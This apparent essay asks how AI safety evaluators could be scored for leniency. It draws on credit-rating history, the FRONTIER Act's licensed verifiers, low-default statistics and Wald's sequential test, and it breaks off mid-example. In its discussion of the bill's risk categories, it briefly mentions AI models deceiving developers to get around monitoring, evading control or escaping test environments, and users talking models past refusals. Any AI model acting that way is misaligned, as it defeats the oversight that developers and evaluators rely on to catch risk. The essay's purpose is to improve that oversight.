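# Scoring AI safety assessments when catastrophic failures leave no record

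## What is an AI safety assessment, and what would it mean to score one?

An AI safety assessment is a stated judgement that an AI model's risk, or one part of that risk, is low enough for some use. Most debate about these assessments concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing one, a company tests, for instance, whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An evaluator, which may be the company, an outside organisation or a government institute, then uses the results to judge whether the risk is low enough.

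AI safety assessments resemble credit ratings. A rating agency also judges a risk for people who cannot easily judge it themselves, and the party whose product it rates often pays for the rating. But borrowers default often enough that anyone can compare old ratings with later defaults, and that comparison helped to expose the inflated mortgage ratings of the 2000s. The AI failures that matter most are rare or have never happened, so safety assessments need to be checked against something else. Without such a check, an evaluator who habitually underestimates risk might go undetected for longer than a lenient credit rater did. Possible substitutes for the missing defaults include lesser incidents, a model's behaviour in ordinary use, repeat assessments, deliberately planted faults, forecasts and insurance prices, but it is not obvious that any of them would work.

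### Who assesses, and who pays

A model's developer is the first to evaluate it, using its own staff. The developer also decides whether to release the model, and normally publishes a report on the tests alongside it. It has the most to gain from a favourable verdict, which is the usual argument for bringing in outsiders. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, makes that argument in its explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), saying that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks. The Center also concedes that evaluations which reliably measure what their designers intend are notoriously hard to build, and outside assessors face the same difficulty.

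Outside evaluators include university groups, firms and nonprofits such as METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Developers hire some of them on contract, and charitable grants fund others. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third parties, amid doubts about the science and the field's independence.

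Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by outsiders in government institutes, academia and evaluation organisations for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published in November 2026. The reports covered March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer. Of the 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. A company may have fixed a problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, which makes evaluators harder to score. If an evaluator reports a hazard and no harm follows, the evaluator may have exaggerated or the developer may have quietly repaired the fault, and readers usually can't tell which from the public record.

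### Four kinds of claim

"The model is safe" can mean several things, and different events would show each of them wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would have developers or their verifiers make all the main kinds of safety judgement, and its definitions are concrete enough to work with. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

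The simplest claim is that a dangerous capability lies below some threshold. Under the bill, large developers must set risk thresholds and assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, such as giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. To refute a finding that a model lacks such a capability, someone has to get the model to demonstrate it. This could happen in a laboratory without harming anyone, so capability claims are probably the easiest to prove wrong. They are harder to prove right, because testers who didn't find a capability may not have tried hard enough.

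A model may also be able to do harm but rarely do it, and a claim that harmful behavior is rare is a claim about a rate. The bill's catastrophic risks include a model that evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so a verifier who accepts a developer's precautions has to judge how likely such conduct is. Developers would have to report, among other events, a model deceiving them to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased risk. One such event would refute a claim that the model never does this, but nobody could use it to refute a claim that the model rarely does this without also knowing how much the model had been running and how many similar events had gone unnoticed.

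Someone who makes a claim about safeguards takes the danger as given and says that something protects against it. The bill would require developers to have a third party assess whether their mitigations work, and to describe how they secure the model's weights, the numbers set in training that let anyone with a copy run the model. A theft of the weights would show that this security had failed. A user talking the model past its refusals would show that the refusals had failed, and a model getting out of its test environment would show the same of containment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted new wording on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

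Then there is the claim that overall risk is low enough, which is the one most people want and the hardest to mark. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. In symbols, with expected benefit B, probability of catastrophe p and loss L, the claim is that B > pL. Take a model with $20 billion of expected benefit and a possible catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. It passes at any p below 20 per cent. If the true figure is 15 per cent, an evaluator who passes it is right by the bill's standard, and roughly one time in seven a catastrophe follows anyway. If the true figure is 40 per cent, an evaluator who passes it is wrong, and more often than not nothing happens. No single event shows this claim to be false.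 (The definition also gives no rate of exchange between lives and revenue, so two honest evaluators could agree on every probability and still disagree on the verdict.)

### Luck, noise and leniency

Scoring an assessment means comparing what the evaluator said with what turned out to be true, using a rule set in advance for what counts as a hit or a miss. This requires a dated statement specific enough to be wrong and a later fact to check it against. The score covers all of the evaluator's assessments, because a single result is weak evidence of anyone's judgement.

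A lenient evaluator systematically judges risk to be lower than the evidence supports. If pᵢ is the probability of catastrophe that the evaluator states for model i, and qᵢ is the probability that the evidence supported, then the evaluator is lenient when the average of pᵢ − qᵢ is clearly below zero. The evidence has to include what a diligent evaluator with the same access would have found, because otherwise an evaluator could avoid being counted as lenient by not looking. This definition does not depend on motive. An evaluator may be lenient because a client pays it, because its staff like the people they are judging, or because weaknesses in its tests consistently lead it to underestimate risk.

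Suppose there are ten models, each with evidence supporting a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in its first year of use. One evaluator says 0.5 per cent for every model, which is too lenient by a factor of four. Another says 1 per cent for five of the models and 3 per cent for the other five, which is inaccurate but unbiased, since the errors cancel. A careful evaluator says 2 per cent for all ten, but one of the models could still cause a catastrophe through bad luck. If the models fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the ten is about 18 per cent. In the other 82 per cent of cases there is no catastrophe, and the evaluator who said 0.5 per cent has the best record of the three.

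Even unbiased noise in evaluators' estimates can bias published assessments when developers choose their evaluators. Suppose two evaluators would honestly estimate the risk from the same model at 1 per cent and 3 per cent. If the developer can guess which one will give the lower estimate and hires that one, published assessments will tend to understate the risk, even though neither evaluator is biased.

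Excessive strictness can also go unscored, for a different reason. When a rating agency is too harsh on a borrower, the borrower can often still borrow at a higher interest rate, and repayment then counts as evidence against the rating. When a developer withholds a model on an evaluator's advice, there is no such record. Nobody learns whether the model would have done harm, and the people who would have benefited from it mostly don't know that they would have. Excessive strictness is still an error under a standard that weighs benefits against risks. So the lack of a record is compatible with evaluators being too lenient or too strict.

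### Plans to license verifiers

This has become urgent because legislators want to license private evaluators whom the developers would choose and pay. The FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious plan. Under its July text, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO must report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

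The bill is not law. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there in September. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee markup that month. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. On 19 November, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later. The details given here are from the July text and may change.

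Some states have already acted. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a multiyear pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the pilot and two less advanced efforts: Virginia has told a state commission to study the model, and California's SB 813, which would have offered certified developers a shield from tort liability, failed this session. Illinois legislators instead passed a requirement for independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The federal bill would stop states from adding such obligations. Its clause on state law targets closely related frontier-safety statutes, including the Illinois one, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

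Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the laboratories do, and that any test they wrote into a statute would soon be out of date. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has therefore proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the outcome and licenses private regulators to pursue it, and the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act because it licenses organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate and leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

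Competition under that kind of accountability would be a good answer to leniency if the outcomes occurred. The FRONTIER Act tries to supply the accountability by requiring the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. But "acceptable" is again defined by the B > pL standard, so unless there is a disaster, the department can establish a failure only by making or ordering another assessment. Even after a disaster, courts would seldom get to examine the IVO's work, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from suits over catastrophic losses unless a victim can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity may be necessary to get anyone to enter the business, but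 it removes one way of holding IVOs accountable for outcomes. Developers and IVOs must also keep unredacted reports for at least five years, which is short if the event that would test a report happens once in twenty years, and the public gets only redacted copies.

The plainest criticism, made in AI Frontiers, is that developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers, who then have a reason to please them. AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. The federal bill addresses part of this problem. For the separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, it bans payment that depends on the result and bars either party from holding a financial interest in the other. For IVOs, it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to later regulation and calls for yearly reports on their independence from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes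 for Congress. The ban on result-dependent payment is worth having, but it doesn't remove an auditor's fear of losing the client next year. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues from the accounting profession's experience that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint that does not depend on fees. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that many of its members receive money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, and that some of those charities' donors have invested in AI companies. Staff also move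 between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. To the reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold their shares, he answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions.

Bak-Coleman is right that the ties exist and bear on public trust, but it is much less clear which way they would bias a verdict. A developer's fee pushes towards leniency. Grants from donors who fear that AI could end humanity might instead favour evaluators who find danger, because that is what the donors care about, while friendships with laboratory staff might push back towards leniency. His test of independence comes from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew everything about a conflict would have materially less trust in the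 assessment. That is a sensible test of trust, but passing or failing it does not establish whether an evaluator's verdicts are accurate.

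## How did default records expose lenient credit ratings?

Rating agencies have had a conflict of interest since the 1970s, when they began charging bond issuers instead of investors for ratings. The records that exposed their lenient mortgage ratings came late. The agencies had published corporate default statistics for years, but these didn't reveal the problem because they didn't cover mortgage borrowers.

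### Default rates and the Gini ratio

S&P Global, one of the three big rating agencies, publishes a default study every year. Its analysts take all the companies that had a rating on 1 January, sort them by grade, and count how many in each grade default by 31 December. Each company counts once, however much it owes. Defaults include missed payments and distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gets its lenders to accept materially less than it promised. Distressed exchanges made up 59 per cent of the 145 defaults in 2024. S&P has to judge whether the borrower was distressed and whether the lenders lost out, so even in credit, the record used to score ratings depends partly on the rater's own judgement.

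These are the one-year default rates for 1981 to 2024, in per cent. Grades of BBB and above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative.

| Rating | Long-term average | Worst year | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AA | 0.02 | 0.38 (2008) | 0.00 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.38 (2008) | 0.00 |
| BBB | 0.14 | 0.99 (2002) | 0.00 |
| BB | 0.56 | 4.24 (1982) | 0.20 |
| B | 2.93 | 13.84 (1991) | 0.25 |
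| CCC/C | 26.12 | 49.46 (2009) | 15.24 |

Average default rates rise at every step down the scale, as they should. But a one-year window favours the agency, because agencies tend to cut a company's rating as it gets into trouble, so few companies still have a good one when they default. The Swedish property company Samhallsbyggnadsbolaget had an investment-grade rating a year before it defaulted in March 2024, but had lost it by 1 January, so its default doesn't count against the investment grades. In 2025, S&P Global counted 19 per cent fewer defaults. Sheridan (2026) reports in *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* that no company then rated investment grade defaulted that year, but one of the defaulters had held such a rating a year earlier. Over longer windows, even some AAA companies defaulted. Among AAA financial companies, 0.2 per cent did so within three years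 and 0.94 per cent within ten.

S&P also condenses its record into a single number, the Gini ratio, which measures how well the ratings ranked borrowers by risk. It is calculated from a curve. With companies ordered from the worst rating to the best, the curve shows the share of all defaulters found in the first 10 per cent of companies, the first 20 per cent, and so on. Random ratings would give a straight diagonal, while perfect ratings would put every defaulter at the front, so the curve would reach 100 per cent almost at once. The Gini ratio is the area between the actual curve and the diagonal, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the diagonal, so random ratings score 0 and perfect ones score 100 per cent.

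Suppose 20 out of 1,000 companies default, with 10 among the 100 worst-rated, 8 among the next 400 and 2 among the 500 best-rated. The Gini ratio is then about 57 per cent. S&P's ratings score much higher, with a weighted average of 82.9 per cent over one year. The one-year ratio reached 89.4 per cent in 2024, because 97 of the 130 defaulters rated at the start of the year were in the CCC/C category. Over seven years the average drops to 69.2 per cent, since it is harder to rank borrowers further ahead.

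The Gini ratio is a poor test for leniency because it doesn't measure the level of risk. If every number of defaulters in the example were five times higher, the best-rated group would default at a rate of 2 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent, and an investor who relied on the old rate would lose heavily. Yet the Gini ratio would rise slightly, to about 62 per cent, because even the perfect curve rises more slowly when there are more defaulters. So a rater who underestimates everyone's risk in the same proportion can score as well as an accurate one.

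To catch that kind of error, someone has to compare the losses in each grade with a figure that the rater gave in advance. S&P describes its ratings as a view of the rank order of default risk, which commits it to little, but Moody's publishes benchmarks. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) reports that the expected five-year loss on a bond with Moody's top rating, Aaa, should be below 0.0016 per cent, or $16 on a $1 million bond. This was a preliminary report by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, and the commissioners had not approved it. A limit that low should be easy to exceed, but so few Aaa bonds are expected to default that it takes a great many of them to tell a true Aaa from a bond that is several times riskier.

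### A nearly perfect year

S&P's study of corporate defaults recorded only 24 in 2007, none of them by investment-grade companies. The overall default rate of 0.37 per cent was the lowest since 1981. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's made 8,109 downgrades of structured securities in the same year. S&P's study did not reflect such downgrades because it covers companies, such as manufacturers, utilities, banks and insurers. Mortgage securities are separate products with their own ratings, so a good record on companies was weak evidence of how well the same agencies would rate them.

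A residential mortgage-backed security starts with a pool of home loans. The arranger sells bonds backed by the pool in layers called tranches. Homeowners' payments go to the top tranche first, and losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top can be much safer than the average loan. In a typical deal, about 80 per cent of the bonds by value were AAA. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, bought tranches from many mortgage deals, often BBB ones, and sold new tranches backed by them. Roughly three quarters of the new tranches were again AAA. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of these CDOs. By value, it gave Aaa to 90 per cent of the mortgage securities and 84 per cent of the CDOs.

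Whether this was reasonable depended on how often the loans would default together. Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission illustrate this with two bonds, each with a 50 per cent chance of paying nothing, and a senior tranche that fails only if both do. If the bonds are independent, the senior tranche fails 25 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, it fails 50 per cent of the time, so the layering has not reduced the risk. A national fall in house prices makes many homeowners default at once, which moves the whole market towards the second case. Moody's model for the better grades of home loan ran through 1,250 economic scenarios, but house prices in those scenarios rose by about 4 per cent a year on average.

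Mortgage securities had a good record of their own. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* that AAA mortgage securities issued before 2003 had lost only about 0.02 per cent of their principal by the end of 2013. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that Moody's upgraded structured securities more than twice as often as it downgraded them in 2005 and 2006. A diligent investor who checked the old ratings in 2006 would have found little wrong. But nearly all the good results depended on the same fact, that house prices had not yet fallen across the country, so thousands of securities that paid on time amounted to far fewer independent observations.

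### From bad loans to missed payments

National house prices peaked around the end of 2005. During 2006 abnormally many borrowers defaulted within three months of taking out a mortgage, and missed payments rose at first mainly among subprime borrowers, who had weak credit histories. Somebody who defaults that fast probably couldn't afford the loan, which suggests bad lending more than bad luck. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of Moody's ratings business, forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007. On 18 January 2007 Moody's itself reported that loans behind securities from late 2005 and early 2006 were going into foreclosure much faster than older loans had at the same age.

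Investors reacted before the agencies did. In January 2006, the data firm Markit launched the ABX indices, which track the price of insuring subprime mortgage securities against default through credit default swaps. Each group of 20 securities has five indices, one for each rating level. An index starts at 100 and falls as the insurance becomes more expensive. On 27 February 2007, when the BBB tranches issued in the second half of 2006 were two to eight months old, their index stood at 67.13.

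Moody's took longer to change its mind. On 7 March it wrote that it was generally too soon to tell whether losses on the 2006 loans would materially exceed its original expectations. On 20 April it projected losses of 6 to 8 per cent on those loans, and did not expect to downgrade a material number of bonds rated A or higher. The mass downgrades began on 10 July, when S&P put 612 subprime tranches on watch and Moody's downgraded 399 from 2006, worth $5.3 billion. Two days later S&P downgraded 498 of its 612. The agencies were still mostly downgrading the lower tranches. All but one of Moody's 399 had originally been rated Baa, its version of BBB, or below.

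Moody's did not become much stricter with new business after admitting the error. After 10 July it rated another $119 billion of mortgage securities and gave 90 per cent of them Aaa. It had made some changes to its methods by then, but the securities issued in the second half of 2007 performed about as badly as those of 2006.

Failures to pay, which the staff call impairments, came even later. The table shows the sequence for a mortgage security issued in mid-2006.

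| Signal | Date | Time since the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually early loan defaults | during 2006 | under 6 months |
| BBB index down by about a third | February 2007 | 8 months |
| First mass downgrades, nearly all of lower tranches | July 2007 | 12 months |
| First significant fall in the AAA indices | August 2007 | 13 months |
| Baa impairments jump | April 2008 | 21 months |
| Aaa downgrades begin in earnest | mid-2008 | 2 years |
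| A number of Aaa securities fail to pay | spring 2009 | nearly 3 years |

An investor who waited for Aaa securities to miss payments needed almost three years to see that the ratings were wrong, while one who watched the underlying loans needed a few months. The loans were useful because there were so many of them and because homeowners owe a payment every month. Without their payment records, there would have been little to react to in February 2007, when none of the 2006 securities was much more than a year old.

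Downgrades are also a less reliable measure of how bad the ratings were than impairments, because a downgrade is only the rater's revised opinion. Moody's eventually downgraded about 80 per cent of the 2006 mortgage securities it had rated Aaa, but just under 10 per cent were impaired. Counting downgrades as failures would have overstated the failure rate about eightfold. The gap was much smaller for CDOs: Moody's downgraded over 90 per cent of the Aaa bonds, and about 80 per cent missed payments of principal. An agency can make its earlier ratings look worse than they were by panicking, or better by resisting downgrades.

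Rescues also complicate the default record. Lehman Brothers had ratings in the A range from all three big agencies when it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. AIG, the insurer, had much the same ratings the day before the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and it never defaulted. The Commission's staff point out that if the agencies assumed such firms were too big to fail, their ratings may have been accurate. AIG's rating was correct by the default record, but because the government rescued the company.

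### How wrong were the mortgage ratings?

Ospina and Uhlig argue that the usual story is exaggerated. They assembled monthly payment data on more than 143,000 mortgage securities and added up losses through 2013 for those issued up to 2008. AAA securities had lost 2.3 per cent of their principal on average. Those backed by subprime loans, which got most of the blame, had lost only 0.4 per cent. The worst AAA losses, 6.5 per cent, came from Alt-A loans, a category between prime and subprime that often lacked full paperwork. About three quarters of AAA securities lost little enough to deserve the rating in hindsight. Overall, AAA securities returned roughly 2.4 to 3.3 per cent a year, compared with yields of 3 to 4 per cent on ten-year US government bonds in 2008.

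Ospina and Uhlig also tested whether the agencies had ranked the securities correctly. AAA securities were more likely than AA ones to lose some principal, 28 per cent against 16 per cent, but most of these losses were small. They then used credit scores and other information from the time of issue to estimate each security's chance of losing more than a tenth of its principal. By this measure, only 3 per cent of AAA securities looked riskier than the average AA one. They conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest.

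I find the ranking result persuasive, but it has the same weakness as the Gini ratio, since ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high.

The paper's own figures show that the ratings understated the level of risk. Moody's ten-year benchmark for Aaa allows an expected loss of 0.0055 per cent, and the average AAA loss was about 400 times that. For AAA securities issued from 2006 to 2008, the average loss was 4.8 per cent, nearly 900 times the benchmark. AA securities from those years, one grade down, lost more than half their principal. Ospina and Uhlig concede that the losses were far too large for the AAA grade, and say they call the performance "ok" only in comparison with the popular account. They also leave out CDOs, where the ratings failed worst.

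The market reacted early, but Ospina and Uhlig's findings count against the ABX as a measure of how bad the losses were, because it was too pessimistic about the safest tranches. The fall in the BBB index was warranted, since over 80 per cent of the 2006 Baa tranches ended up impaired. But subprime AAA securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost only about 0.7 per cent, and Ospina and Uhlig cite earlier research which found that no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could justify the prices of the AAA indices during the crisis.

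Luck is a harder problem, because a benchmark is an average over many possible futures and only one of them happened. National house prices had fallen 31 per cent by early 2009, after which even a fair rating could look terrible. Ospina and Uhlig estimate that each extra percentage point of decline in house prices between 2006 and 2009 added about half a percentage point to a security's losses. After allowing for house prices, they still find that later securities did worse than earlier ones, and they cautiously accept that rating standards had slipped.

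Benmelech and Dlugosz compare the size of downgrades to structured securities and corporate bonds. In 2002 Moody's downgraded 30 per cent of the corporate bonds it rated at least once, but the average cut was only 1.8 notches, a notch being the smallest step on the scale. The average cut to a structured security was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. Over those two years Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of them from AAA. They argue that the corrections should have been smaller if the original ratings had been about right.

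These large downgrades suggest that the ratings were inflated but don't prove it by themselves, because layering makes a tranche's rating very sensitive to the pool beneath it. In March 2007 Moody's calculated that a plausible-looking shock to subprime securities could lower the ratings of some CDO bonds by ten notches or more. Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves put much of the blame on statistical models that failed to allow for many defaults at once. Whether an agency inflated a rating on purpose or relied on a faulty model matters less for scoring than it might seem, because the rating can be lenient either way.

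The best evidence that the agencies went beyond honest modelling comes from inside the rating process. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs and compared the share of each deal that a top agency rated AAA with the share its own model supported. An earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009), gives the details. On average the agency added 12.1 percentage points to the model's AAA share, and 84 per cent of its adjustments were upwards. The additions were largest where the model supported the least AAA. The agency raised the AAA share from 42.6 to 69.4 per cent in the bottom fifth of deals, but added almost nothing in the top fifth.

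Analysts could reasonably adjust for information missing from the model, but the managers' experience and the deals' extra protections, such as insurance, did not explain the additions. CDOs with bigger additions also had more downgrades later. The draft also reports that only 1.4 per cent of AAA CDOs completed between January 1997 and March 2007 met the agency's published default standard for AAA, and most met only the AA standard. If the ratings had followed the model's results and the published standard, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB.

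If that is right, the agency had been lenient about CDOs for up to ten years before the mass downgrades of July 2007, and the intervals in the table cover only the last part of that period. It would also mean that anyone with the agency's files could have found the leniency without waiting for defaults, by checking its ratings against its own rules, but outsiders did not have those files in time.

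There is less agreement about whether issuers shopped around for the most lenient agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden or avoided harsher ratings. But more than 80 per cent of tranches had two or three ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs, found instead that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that an agency raised its ratings when its competitor used more lenient assumptions, which would make a second rating a weaker check on the first.

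### Municipal bonds and the opposite error

US municipal bonds show that a rater can leave an error uncorrected for years even when the data that reveal it are available. States, cities and their agencies rarely default, yet for decades raters gave them lower grades than companies of similar risk. As a result, municipal bonds defaulted much less often than corporate bonds of the same grade.

Moody's knew about the gap and defended it. It said municipal investors wanted fine distinctions among very safe bonds, nearly all of which would fall in the top few grades of the corporate scale. That is a decent reason to have two scales, but not to use the same letters on both. A Gini ratio for each scale would not have revealed the problem, because each scale could rank its own borrowers well.

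Moody's and Fitch moved their municipal ratings to a common scale only in 2010, after Connecticut sued all three big agencies over the difference. Cities pay for their ratings just as companies do, so payment by the issuer does not always lead to leniency. Bargaining power may explain the contrast. A bank that brought dozens of mortgage deals a year could take valuable business elsewhere, while a town that sold a bond every few years had little influence over an agency. Many towns instead bought insurance that gave their bonds the insurer's AAA rating.

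## How many outcomes does it take to tell a lenient assessor from a strict one?

An AI evaluator has assessed perhaps a few dozen models, and with luck none has caused a catastrophe. That record is still evidence, and a short calculation shows how strong it is.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that n models each run for a year, that each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in that year, and that they fail independently. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean record surprising, so the usual convention is to reject any p that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

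p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Thirty models that run for two years without a catastrophe give sixty model-years, which puts the bound at about 4.9 per cent a year. That rules out an annual risk of 10 per cent per model, but the record is consistent with both 0.01 per cent and 4 per cent, and the latter would mean more than one catastrophe a year on average across thirty models. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent would take nearly 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or about a thousand years with thirty models running.

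### Loan portfolios without defaults

Banks have the same problem with loans to governments, other banks and large specialised projects, where years can pass without a default. Basel II, the international capital rules of 2004, based the capital a bank must hold partly on the bank's own estimates of default risk. The obvious estimate for a portfolio with no defaults is zero, which would treat the loans as riskless.

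Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the upper bound as the estimate. Their example has 800 borrowers, with 100 in the best grade, A, 400 in B and 300 in C, and nobody defaults in a year. For grade C, the formula above gives a bound of 0.99 per cent. Grade A has so few borrowers that its bound would be nearly 3 per cent, which is implausible for the best grade. But if the ranking is right, A's default rate can't exceed B's or C's, so the worst case for A is that all three grades share one rate. That rate can be estimated from all 800 borrowers, which lowers A's bound to 0.37 per cent.

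If there are a few defaults, the bound becomes the rate at which that many defaults or fewer would occur 5 per cent of the time. Pluto and Tasche also drop the assumption of independence. In their second model, a common factor representing the economy affects every borrower at once, with a correlation of 12 per cent between the values of any two borrowers' assets, the lowest figure in Basel II's formula for companies. These are the 95 per cent bounds on the annual default rate, in per cent:

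| Record of the 800 borrowers | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defaults in one year, independent | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Two defaults in B and one in C, independent | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| No defaults in one year, correlated | 1.31 | 1.45 | 2.78 |
| No defaults in five years, correlated | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Correlation makes the clean year much less informative, because one good year for the economy could explain all 800 results. Five clean years are much more informative because they probably include different economic conditions.

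Basel II required at least five years of data for these estimates and told banks to be conservative where data were scarce. It also let them use default rates from outside ratings, although some specialised loans had too few rated borrowers for comparison. Pluto and Tasche proposed their method as one way to meet the requirement for conservatism, subject to the supervisor's approval. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, calls it widely used. Requiring conservatism where data are scarce puts the burden of missing data on whoever claims that the risk is low, which seems right for AI as well.

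The method would not be simple to apply. Someone has to choose the confidence level, and the choice changes the result. For the same year without defaults, grade A's bound is 0.09 per cent at 50 per cent confidence and 0.86 per cent at 99.9 per cent. Pluto and Tasche prefer moderate levels and think supervisors should set one level for everybody. The method also assumes that the ranking is correct, and in AI the ranking might come from the evaluator under suspicion.

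A bound is also a poor way to detect leniency. Pluto and Tasche doubt that theirs would add much to checks on a bank's estimates, because experts' figures would normally be well below it. The same problem arises with AI. Sixty model-years will pass without a failure 97.6 per cent of the time if the true annual risk is 0.04 per cent per model, and 99.4 per cent of the time if it is 0.01 per cent, so a clean record is almost no evidence for one figure over the other.

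### Wald's sequential test

The more direct approach is to set the two rates against each other and keep observing until one of them wins. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a way to do this. Let p₀ be the failure rate that the rater states and p₁ the higher rate that would make the rater lenient. After each observation, the tester works out how much more probable the record is under p₁ than under p₀, and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. The logarithm is convenient because it turns the ratio into a running total that starts at zero:

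- each failure adds ln(p₁/p₀);
- each year without a failure subtracts ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)), which is tiny when failures are rare.

The tester stops when the total reaches either of two thresholds, calling the rater lenient at the upper one and accurate at the lower one. The thresholds depend on how often the tester will accept being wrong. If the tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of calling an accurate rater lenient and the same chance of calling a lenient rater accurate, the thresholds are about plus and minus ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

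The average length of the test follows in three steps. Suppose that the rater really is lenient. The total then ends near +2.94 in 95 per cent of tests and near −2.94 in the other 5 per cent, so its average final value is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65. Next comes the average movement of the total per observation:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The first term is what a failure adds, multiplied by how often failures happen. The second is negative, and is what a clean year takes away, multiplied by how often clean years happen. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rates, a standard measure of how quickly data from one distribution will expose a claim that they came from another. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. Finally, the average final total must equal the average movement per observation times the average number of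 observations, N, so

N ≈ 2.65 / D

Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, gives the full derivation. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. A long wait under Wald's test is therefore not the result of choosing an inefficient test.

### Two raters with the same leniency

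Based on long-run averages from S&P Global, borrowers rated BBB default at 0.14 per cent a year and those rated BB at 0.56 per cent. A credit rater who gives BBB ratings to borrowers who deserve BB therefore understates the risk by a factor of four. Each default adds ln 4, or 1.386, to the total, and each borrower-year without a default subtracts 0.0042. D is then 0.0056 × 1.386 − 0.9944 × 0.0042, or about 0.0036.

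An AI evaluator might pass models as having a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 0.04 per cent, again four times the estimate. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

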